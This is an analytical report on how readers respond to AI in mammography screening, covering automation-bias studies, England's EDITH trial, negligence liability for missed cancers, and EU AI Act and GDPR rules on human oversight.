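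Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. In the 14 cases where AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they could see AI's result. In another 14 cases, where AI had marked something in a healthy woman, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

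Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study's lead author attributed the missed cancers partly to reduced search. But the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 places per second instead of 0.47, a difference that seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers probably also saw some of these tumours but judged them harmless because AI had not marked them.

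AI support can still help on balance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA, overall accuracy was higher with AI than without it, but neither sensitivity nor specificity showed a clear change.

### How the same readers can trust AI too much and too little

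The same readers can both over-rely on AI and mistrust it, following it when it wrongly clears a woman and dismissing it when it rightly flags one. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* instead describes overreliance and mistrust as two ends of one scale, with the best results somewhere in the middle.

When AI marks an area, the reader can inspect it and, if it looks harmless, dismiss it with some confidence. In screening, this will nearly always be right. When AI marks nothing, the reader has no particular area to inspect and must decide how hard to keep looking and how seriously to take a faint suspicion. Trusting AI's clearance is also nearly always right. But both habits lead to fewer recalls, so a reader who has them will miss some cancers that AI found and some that it didn't. The 168 readings that turned negative and the six that turned positive in Stockholm fit this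 pattern.

If this is right, telling readers to trust AI more won't help much. They might catch some of the cancers they now dismiss, but they would also be more likely to believe AI when it clears a case.

The readers Taib and colleagues studied may have been less sceptical of AI than their improved specificity suggests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall without AI and only two with it. The software displayed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, and hers scored 35 or less. In the 758-examination study, a woman needed a score of 40 for AI to flag her. The readers may have dismissed AI's marks, or they may have believed its low scores.

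### Deciding before seeing AI's opinion

A programme can ask readers to record a decision before AI's result appears. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw AI's result from the start, and the other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

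Radiologists who decided before seeing AI's opinion were less influenced by it. They reported 65% of the abnormalities that AI had flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. They did slightly better when AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right, at least for the abnormalities on which experts usually agree. Overall accuracy was about the same (90% against 91%), and deciding first took no longer. This AI system was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it led to some errors.

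Readers who made a blind first reading also rarely changed their minds, revising only 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with AI. They were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. A blind first reading therefore leaves disagreements unresolved, and a screening programme that uses one should automatically send disputed cases to somebody else instead of leaving that choice to the reader. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study were much more willing to reconsider, but accepting a warning in that study only sent the case to a conference.

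Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, ran a similar test with 20 students, who searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with tumours pasted in. Students missed 21% of the tumours when they searched before seeing the computer's marks and 29% when the marks were there from the start, with no rise in false alarms. The benefit came from cases where the computer had marked the wrong place. When its mark was correct, searching first made students miss more tumours (11% against 6%), and when it had marked nothing, the order made no clear difference. Searching first may therefore do little about the clearances that misled the NHS readers.

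Readers may also search less carefully if they know that AI's marks are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look when they expected marks to follow. Her student participants still did better overall when they searched before seeing the marks, but they weren't reading hundreds of cases a day with AI they had learned to trust.

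Recording the reader's decision before showing AI's result would help with accountability, even if accuracy stays the same. A reviewer looking at an interval cancer could see whether the reader had suspected something and then deferred to AI, or had never suspected anything. When AI's result is visible from the start, the reviewer can't tell from the record which happened.

### Confidence, uncertainty and training

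Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident AI is in each result, but the evidence that this prevents automation bias is weak. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every abnormality, with a red triangle if it reached 60%. Those who saw AI's results from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities that scored just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. A few points' difference in confidence can't justify such a jump, so the readers were mostly responding to the triangle. Among those who decided before seeing AI's results, the figures were 25% and 40%.

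Explaining the AI's predictions may not help much. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explaining the predictions did not reverse the loss.

A different approach is to tell readers when to ignore AI. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues presented a version of this approach at the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones: positive results that readers can rely on, negative results that they can rely on, and uncertain results, for which they should use their own judgment. Mean sensitivity was 95.0% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

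These are the largest gains of any remedy here, and they address the right problem, because the guidance warns readers not to treat every clearance as reliable. But the area under the curve did not differ statistically significantly, so readers may just have become more willing to recall women, with a loss of specificity too small for the study to detect. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared were free of cancer, which implies that roughly half the women in the test had it. Bahl said the method needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

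There are many proposals for training readers and giving them feedback on outcomes, but much less measurement of whether either helps. The Strasbourg readers had a 30-minute session and a page on AI's common failures, and London's arbitrators also had training, but everyone within each study got the same preparation, so neither study can show whether it helped. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, proposes that readers write a line each time they and AI disagree. If this log were linked to later diagnoses, readers could see which of AI's marks they wrongly dismiss. But the log would leave out women whom both AI and the reader cleared, so a service would also have to review interval cancers that AI had missed. According to RSNA, Dratsch also suggested that making readers feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias.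 That is plausible, but a reader who fears blame for overruling AI might defer to it more.

### From the laboratory to the screening list

Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer at an ordinary screen, and this changes how people read. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers among real screening cases but found the same cancers when half the cases had cancer. Experiments can't correct for this just by reweighting their results, because reweighting changes the mix of women but not how readily readers recalled them in the laboratory. When the Strasbourg researchers adjusted their results to a cancer rate of 0.6%, the recall rate was 20.8% with AI as first reader and 16.8% with a radiologist, four to five times the English rate.

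Overreliance on AI's clearances could be worse when cancers are rare, because a reader who expects to find nothing will readily accept a clearance. Kunar reviews earlier experiments that point this way, in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare. Readers in laboratory experiments also tend to lack the patient's earlier mammograms, which would help them reject false marks and might give them the confidence to overrule a wrong clearance.

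However, experiments contain far more AI mistakes than a real screening list does. In one screening practice that AuntMinnie described in 2026, AI missed 15 of 171 diagnosed cancers. If radiologists' sensitivity for those 15 fell by 32 percentage points, as it did among the NHS readers, the practice would miss about five more cancers, or 3% of the total. AI's help with the other 156 could easily make up for that.

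Results from live practice are more consistent with a small or positive net effect than with a large harm. Cancer detection in that practice did not change significantly after AI was introduced. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that, in a prospective study of 95 radiologists, AI support raised general radiologists' detection to about the level of breast specialists. Neither result shows how many cancers readers noticed but then dismissed because AI had marked nothing.

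## England: the EDITH trial and who answers for an NHS recall decision

The NHS has not adopted AI for routine breast screening, partly because it is unclear how readers respond to it. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) concluded that the evidence did not support using it. The committee, which advises ministers and the NHS, thought AI might either reduce or increase workload, recalls and missed cancers. No prospective study had compared a whole screening pathway that used AI with the existing one, so nobody knew what readers would do with AI's results. The committee's reviewers also doubted the assumptions in an early version of Sharma and colleagues' simulation.

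Hologic, which makes mammography machines, urged the committee to introduce AI gradually, beginning with triage. The committee thought this unlikely to work, because each use of AI brings different problems and needs its own studies. Public Health England told services in its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) to use AI only in research and to get approval first. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* also requires anyone proposing a change to submit a flowchart of how people would move through screening, which should make them decide where cases go when AI and a clinician disagree.

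### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should supply much of the missing evidence. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals run the trial with about £11 million of public money. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers randomise whole clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same group.

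| Group | Who reads | What AI does | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | Two clinicians | Nothing | Cases chosen under the usual rules |
| AI as second reader | One clinician | Reads after the clinician | Disagreements |
| AI as triage | One clinician if AI rates cancer unlikely, otherwise two | Reads first, and the clinicians know its result | Disagreements, and every case with a very high score |

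In EDITH, a third expert or a panel arbitrates disputed cases, and AI never makes the final decision on them. The triage rules are stricter than those in Sweden's MASAI trial, where two radiologists could dismiss even the highest AI scores between themselves. EDITH sends very high scores to arbitration whatever the readers think. A single reader who wants to recall a woman with a low score also seems to need an arbitrator's agreement, much as in Copenhagen.

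The researchers randomly allocate one AI product to each centre, which uses it to run all three arrangements. If the AI cannot process a woman's images, two clinicians read them, but the researchers still count her in her original group. The results will therefore include the effects of AI failures.

Women take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that in one group AI will look for cancers that the NHS expert "might have missed". The registration's objectives describe this group as "replacing the second reader with AI", although the sheet's wording sounds like the extra check in Aberdeen. A woman who reads the sheet closely can work out that AI replaces the second reader, because the sheet also mentions reading by "at least one NHS expert using AI".

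The sheet also promises that at least two human experts will make final decisions about cancer detection. That can't apply to every all-clear, because if one clinician and AI both clear a woman, no second clinician looks at her mammograms. Most women in the AI-as-second-reader group will be in this position.

Each centre also starts with a short set-up period, in which two clinicians read as usual but may take the AI's result into account. This lets the centre check the system and gives readers time to get used to it. Most of London's arbitrators were new to AI, so this period might make EDITH's arbitration more realistic.

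Recruitment for the EDITH trial had only just begun by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reported on November 23 that Cambridge was the first site and that four AI companies are taking part. The trial started later than planned. When the government announced it in early 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described five AI products and an April start, and the registration later gave May 2026.

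The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Its president in 2025, Katharine Halliday, had called expert clinical oversight "essential" in *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH* and cited a projected 40% shortfall in consultant radiologists by 2028.

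These two concerns are connected because oversight takes time from the scarcest staff. Under the NHS's *Breast screening* guidance on image reading, two advanced radiographic practitioners may double-read a case, but anyone who arbitrates alone must be at consultant level. Arbitrators no longer have to be doctors, and this change, described in Public Health England's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), eases the shortage somewhat.

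### What EDITH can show about arbitration

The trial's primary outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers want to know whether either use of AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, about 11% more than the 8.8 per 1,000 in the English study of 33 centres. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000, about 5% more than that study's recall rate.

With 220,000 women in each group, the margin of error on the difference in detection should be roughly 0.6 per 1,000 either way, or a little more because women on the same clinic day are not independent. A true gain of one per 1,000 would probably be distinguishable from zero. But the registered null hypothesis is a difference of less than one per 1,000. Taken literally, this would require an observed gain of about 1.6 per 1,000, or 18%, which is very demanding. The researchers may mean only that one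 per 1,000 is the smallest gain that would matter.

Either way, the result depends heavily on the arbitrators. In London, AI's extra flags led to only nine more recalls of women with cancer among 45,602 women, or 0.2 per 1,000, a gain too small for EDITH to distinguish from chance. In Aberdeen, senior readers found one more cancer per 1,000 women by reviewing AI-only flags, but they also recalled five more women per 1,000, well over EDITH's limit. Aberdeen kept both human readers, so the comparison is loose. Still, the AI could fail on detection if arbitrators dismiss nearly every AI-only flag, or on recalls if they uphold many of them.

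The trial is not designed to find the best arbitration rule. Some centres may use a single arbitrator and others a panel, but the trial does not randomise women between the two. The researchers can fairly compare reading with and without AI within a centre. But if AI helps more at centres with panels, the reason could be the panels, the AI product or the staff. With about 30 centres and four companies, each product will be used at only seven or eight centres, too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

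A direct test would randomly assign AI-only flags within the same centre to either one arbitrator or a panel. Researchers could also randomise whether arbitrators see AI's score. Either comparison would need far fewer women than EDITH, because it would include only disputed cases.

EDITH could still show how often arbitrators wrongly dismiss AI's flags. The researchers will record arbitrations, reader behaviour, interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screen. Linking these records would produce a much longer list of overruled cancers than the London one, drawn from decisions that affected real patients. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will also test the AI products on stored mammograms. They could then identify women in the ordinary double-reading group whom AI would have flagged and count how many developed cancer.

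Those answers will come late, because recruitment runs until November 2028 and the primary analysis will take place before the interval cancers are known. Three years of follow-up for the last women recruited would end in late 2031. According to a Xinhua report on the trial, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current process. If ministers treat the primary analysis as sufficient proof, they will decide before anyone knows whether the arbitrators' dismissals were right.

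Detecting more cancers would not be enough on its own, either. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, told the BBC that the researchers want to avoid needless recalls and overdiagnosis. The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) also raises concern about overdiagnosis. EDITH will record the size, type and grade of the cancers, which should help, but its primary outcome counts overdiagnosed cancers the same as dangerous ones.

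### A cancer that AI flagged and an arbitrator dismissed

Suppose that Ruth, who is 58, has her mammogram on a day when AI is the second reader. The first reader clears her. AI marks a small area in her left breast, so the case goes to a consultant radiographer who arbitrates alone. He compares the area with her previous mammogram, thinks it hasn't changed and decides against recall. Twenty months later Ruth finds a lump, and doctors diagnose an invasive cancer in the area AI marked.

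The screening service reviews Ruth's old mammograms, as it does for other interval cancers. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* describes these reviews as particularly valuable for educating readers. If the reviewers judge the reading unsatisfactory, the duty of candour requires the service to tell her what went wrong and apologise. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The reviewers' verdict doesn't prove negligence either, because they knew she had cancer when they looked at the images.

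To win compensation for negligence, Ruth would have to prove that the arbitrator's decision fell below the legal standard and that it caused her harm. Under the standard set in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals in the same field would have accepted what they did as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this body's opinion must stand up to logical analysis, so a court can reject a common practice if the reasons for it make no sense.

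Ruth's arbitrator has a good chance of meeting this standard. London's arbitrators dismissed about three quarters of the AI recalls they reviewed for women whose cancers emerged later, so an expert witness could testify that many competent colleagues would have done the same. But the court would look at Ruth's own mammogram, and if the mark showed a suspicious change that a competent arbitrator would have recalled her for, London's figures would not be a defence. If he dismissed the flag without looking at it because AI is usually wrong, his defence would probably fail under *Bolitho*, since arbitration exists to find the cases where it is right.

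*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) is a leading case on misread screening tests. Three women developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in their favour. The judge first had to decide as a matter of fact what was on the slides, and then whether a reasonably competent screener could have treated them as negative. The experts had agreed that a screener needed "absolute confidence" to do so.

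A court could use the same steps for Ruth, but it would find it hard to apply the same level of confidence to mammography. Readers clear many slightly ambiguous areas, and if they recalled every woman who had one, English recall rates would be far above 4%.

The law compares the arbitrator with a competent arbitrator, so the AI's mark does not set the legal standard. The mark is still useful evidence, because it proves that he was shown the right place and so can't argue that the area was easy to overlook. His best protection would be a note of his reasons, like the notes the Aberdeen panels made.

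Even if he was negligent, Ruth must show that a recall would probably have made a difference. Tests after a recall might have missed the tumour, as they did for some women in the Swiss study, or her treatment might have been the same. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a man's chance of surviving cancer from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him no damages for the lost chance, because he would probably not have survived even without the delay. Many women with small breast cancers have a much better outlook, so Ruth might find it easier to prove that the delay mattered. She might also recover damages for harsher treatment that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her.

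If a patient wins a negligence claim over a recall decision, the arbitrator will not normally pay. An NHS trust is liable for the negligence of its employees, and in England a state-run scheme, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, meets the cost from trusts' contributions. The sponsors of EDITH also have insurance, which could matter if the fault lay in the trial's design.

The arbitrator answers personally to his regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council, or to the General Medical Council (GMC) if he is a doctor. The GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. Clinicians rarely lose their registration over a single honest misreading, though they might over a pattern of poor results. Most arbitrators are more likely to face an uncomfortable audit, extra supervision and the knowledge that a woman came to harm.

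Ruth could also argue that the trust itself ran an unsafe system. Perhaps the operating point produced more flags than one arbitrator could examine properly, or the software did not show him the earlier images. Her lawyers would need the service's records on workload, training and thresholds. This claim could succeed even if the arbitrator had done as well as anyone could in his position. But a trust can defend a reading policy by showing that responsible experts supported it, and having used the policy in a trial with ethical approval helps to show that.

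The manufacturer is the least likely to be liable in this version, because its product found the cancer. Ruth might have a case against it if the display misled the arbitrator, for example by marking the wrong breast. Otherwise, it is hard to see what defect caused her injury.

### A cancer that AI and one clinician both missed

Now suppose AI does not flag Ruth and the first reader also clears her. They agree, so nobody arbitrates. When her cancer appears, the record contains two wrong readings, one by the first reader and one by AI, and no sign that anyone suspected cancer.

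The first reader faces the same *Bolam* test as the arbitrator. AI's agreement is not a complete defence, because the reader's job was to examine the images independently. The triage group is more complicated because readers know AI's result before they look. Taib and colleagues found that seeing AI's result made experienced NHS readers much more likely to miss cancers that AI had missed, so an expert might testify that competent readers often make this mistake. English courts do not seem to have decided whether this testimony would excuse the reader or instead count against the service that showed the reader AI's result.

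Ruth's more natural complaint is that the service took away the second clinician. Outside approved research, that policy would be very hard to defend because NHS guidance makes double reading mandatory. But the service was following an approved protocol in EDITH, which protects it. If the NHS later adopts AI nationally, the new guidance will protect services in the same way.

Causation is a bigger obstacle. The Dutch figures from Duijm and colleagues imply that a second radiologist found about 13% of the cancers that the first had missed. Ruth must show that a second clinician would *probably* have led to her recall, which means a likelihood of more than 50%, and 13% is far below that. If the tumour was plain to see, she would have a better chance of proving this, but then the first reader was probably negligent anyway.

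Negligence law can hardly ever hold a service responsible for the cancers missed by removing a reader, even if a study proves there were many, because in any one woman's case a second reader would probably have missed the cancer too. The loss would show up only in population figures, so EDITH and the routine audit of interval cancers matter more than any lawsuit for judging this policy.

The manufacturer is more exposed to liability here. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. But a missed cancer alone doesn't make the software defective, because every reader misses some and buyers know that AI does too. Ruth would have to show something more, such as that a version of the software performed much worse than the manufacturer had claimed.

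Ruth would first have to show that the Act applies. It was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a "product". In EDITH the AI reads mammograms on a cloud service run by a company called CIMAR, so there may be no physical product to base her claim on. She could sue the manufacturer for ordinary negligence instead, but she would need to prove a careless error in software whose workings she has never seen.

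The manufacturer and the service could also dispute who is responsible. The Aberdeen study went ahead without the recalibration that Kheiron had recommended, and its AI flagged more women than expected. If an update to the mammography machines instead made an AI system flag too few women, the manufacturer could blame the service for not recalibrating, and the service could blame the manufacturer for a product that a routine update can disrupt. Their contract might settle who pays. Ruth would probably sue the trust and leave the trust to recover a share of any damages from the manufacturer.

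### What women and readers want

Women generally want a human reader, but they don't necessarily want that reader to be able to overrule a recall. Ongena and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, surveyed 922 Dutch women, and 77.8% agreed that a human check was necessary. They were much less sure who should be responsible for AI's errors. The most common answer was "neither agree nor disagree" for both the developer (44.6%) and the radiologist (39.2%).

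Ozcan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, asked American patients what they would do if AI and the radiologist disagreed. Of these patients, 92.6% said they would have further tests if only the AI recommended recall, and 94.2% said they would if only the radiologist did. Unlike Stockholm's panels, these women treated the two kinds of flag nearly equally.

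That doesn't mean arbitrators should recall everyone AI flags, because it is easy to accept one more test for oneself when answering a survey. A better survey would tell women how many more healthy people a programme would recall if it accepted every AI flag, and ask which rule they preferred. EDITH's interviews with women about why they opt out and whether they find AI acceptable would be a good opportunity to ask.

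Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023, *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*) surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists. Although 38 were positive or somewhat positive about using AI, they were uncertain who would be liable once it was involved in decisions. Mammogram readers in England have more reason to feel secure about money, since their employer pays any compensation, but not about their reputations.

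### Should a named clinician have to decide?

Making a named clinician responsible for each disputed recall makes good practical sense. The clinician can compare earlier mammograms, notice that a woman has reported a lump and explain the decision to her later. People may also look more carefully when their name is on the result. A regulator can retrain a reader or stop them practising, which it cannot do to an algorithm.

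The main objection is that the clinician may get the blame for other people's choices. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, arguing that clinicians could end up doing little more than checking AI's recommendations while remaining legally accountable for the outcome.

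In English screening, this argument is only partly right about the law, because trusts pay the damages, but it is more convincing about everything else. An arbitrator who fears an audit can protect himself by recalling more women, which would harm the healthy women among them. Nobody is likely to investigate him for a needless recall.

If AI saves a screening service thousands of hours of reading, it seems unfair for one arbitrator to carry the blame for the mistakes that the new arrangement makes more likely. EDITH also tests whether AI finds more cancers, so the trial doesn't fully fit the cynical argument of a commentator in The New Statesman (2025) that the push for AI in breast screening comes from the productivity gains of replacing doctors.

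Despite this objection, clinicians should still answer for what they control. Ruth's arbitrator could decide whether to look at the marked area, open the earlier images and record his reasons. The director of screening, the trust or, during the trial, the researchers chose the operating point, the number of cases in his session and the rule that he should decide alone. They can answer for those choices only if there is a record of who made them, on what evidence, and when anyone last checked the results.

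NHS guidance already takes this approach to readers who report mammograms for another service. Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, services should keep these readers within an acceptable workload, which a director of screening should formally agree. A similar sign-off for AI's operating point would take almost no effort, and it would let reviewers of interval cancers examine that decision as well as the arbitrator's judgment.

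National rules may change too. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose tasks include considering how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has taken on a review of product liability that includes AI and other digital products. The European Union has already extended its product liability law to software. EDITH is also developing a method for monitoring AI products after a national rollout, which could detect a fall in performance long before lawsuits would reveal it.

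## European Union: human oversight, automated decisions and product liability

No European Union law prescribes what a screening programme must do when AI and a clinician disagree, but four bodies of law limit its choices. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and overrule high-risk AI systems. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. Medical device law ties each product to its manufacturer's stated purpose, and product liability law determines when the manufacturer must compensate someone its product has injured. Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to medical AI, so lawyers still have to rely on the wording of the laws and on cases about other subjects.

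### The AI Act: people must be able to overrule the system

The AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI sold as a product in its own right is high-risk if one of the product laws listed in the Act covers it and that law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws. It puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an outside assessment. AI that reads mammograms is therefore high-risk, whether a programme uses it as a prompt, for triage or as a second reader.

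The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) campaigned to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law. Legislators did something similar for machinery when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they left medical devices under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* had reported this outcome after the political agreement in May. In December 2025, the Commission proposed such a move for medical devices in a separate revision of device law, so legislators may consider it again.

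Article 14 of the Act, as amended (European Commission, *Article 14*), requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override its output.

A programme that recalled every woman AI flagged, with no way for a clinician to intervene, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, as would software that stopped a reader from recalling a woman AI had cleared. Otherwise the Act leaves programmes a lot of freedom. A single reader, a third reader or a panel could have the power to override AI, and the arbitrator can be someone who has already read the case. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

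It is less clear whether AI may clear women without anyone reading their mammograms. Someone who never opens the images can't override the AI's answer for a particular woman. But oversight only has to be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy, which implies that some systems may act autonomously. A manufacturer could argue that it is enough to monitor detection rates and switch the system off if they fall, although that would do little for a woman whose cancer the system missed.

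### Automation bias and the hospital's duties

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They worry that manufacturers will respond with designs that lead people to reject the AI's output too often. A warning about over-reliance beside every flag might have made London's arbitrators even more dismissive. The reader experiments suggest that such a warning would be more useful when AI has marked nothing.

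The manufacturer must make staff aware of automation bias, although the hospital controls their training and workload, which also affect that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that hospitals share this duty under Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers organisations that use high-risk AI. Their reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention bias.

They also expect automation bias to be hard to prove in court. One wrong decision doesn't show why somebody made it, and in many fields nobody can say what the right decision was. Proof should be easier in screening than in most fields, because a reader judges thousands of mammograms a year and follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer. A programme could count how often each reader dropped a correct suspicion after seeing the AI's result, if it had recorded the reader's opinion beforehand.

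The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the hospital to follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. The people who oversee the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. An arbitrator with too many AI flags to examine properly could reasonably say that the hospital had not provided this support.

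Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for screening, because an interval cancer can appear two or three years after the mammogram. A programme that deleted its logs after six months would often have no record to check when a woman asked whether AI had flagged her mammogram.

Article 26 does not require a hospital to tell women that it uses AI to read their mammograms. Its duty to inform people covers only a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

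### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply to mammography AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments postponed the Act's excessive demands without fixing them.

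Many systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. A manufacturer that has put a model on the market before August 2028 can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether adjusting the operating point would count as a significant change.

Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception probably covers software meant for Sweden's regional health authorities. It is less clear whether it covers software meant for a privately run hospital such as Capio S:t Göran, even though that hospital screens women for the public programme.

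The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which of the manufacturer's duties can be limited because device law already gives equivalent protection. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26, so manufacturers could end up with lighter oversight duties while hospitals keep all of theirs. But device law has only general rules on reducing user error and does not mention automation bias, so it would be hard to argue that it already gives the same protection as Article 14.

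Manufacturers and hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

### Data protection: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a ban with exceptions, so it protects a woman even if she has not objected.

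The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the underlying finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

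Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a hospital could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even if a clinician has the formal power to overrule the AI, a decision may count as automated when the AI's output determines the result in practice. The table applies this reasoning to three rules for reading mammograms.

| Rule | Who clears most women | Who settles a disagreement | Does Article 22 apply? |
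|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians plus AI, with human arbitration | Two clinicians | Arbitrators | Almost certainly not |
| One clinician plus AI | The clinician and AI | Clinicians | Probably not, if the clinician really reads the images |
| No human reading | AI | Nobody, because no second opinion exists | Probably yes |

Arbitration is the easiest case to judge. Stockholm's panels recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only AI had flagged, so they clearly did not draw strongly on AI's flags. The same is true of disputed cases when AI replaces one of the clinicians, as long as people settle those disputes.

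One clinician plus AI is harder to judge because the two nearly always agree. Around Copenhagen, clinicians let AI's reassuring score stand for 99.6% of the women who received one. That rate doesn't prove reliance, although it resembles the pattern in the SCHUFA case, because most women don't have cancer and two clinicians working without AI also agree on the great majority of them. Stronger evidence of reliance would be readers finding far fewer examinations suspicious when they could see AI's score. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists still judged about one in 19 of the examinations tagged "normal" to be suspicious, which is good evidence that they were reading the images for themselves.

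The SCHUFA judgment arguably has less force inside a hospital. The Court was partly trying to close a gap that arose because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA denied making a decision. A hospital that runs AI on its own patients' mammograms is normally responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the decision, so this gap doesn't arise. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment more broadly, and the Court has not yet ruled on a medical case.

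In AI triage, the software alone may decide that a woman gets one reader instead of two, which is arguably an automated decision in its own right. A court would probably not find the effect significant enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, because a clinician still reads her mammogram and, for most women with low scores, the second reading would have changed nothing.

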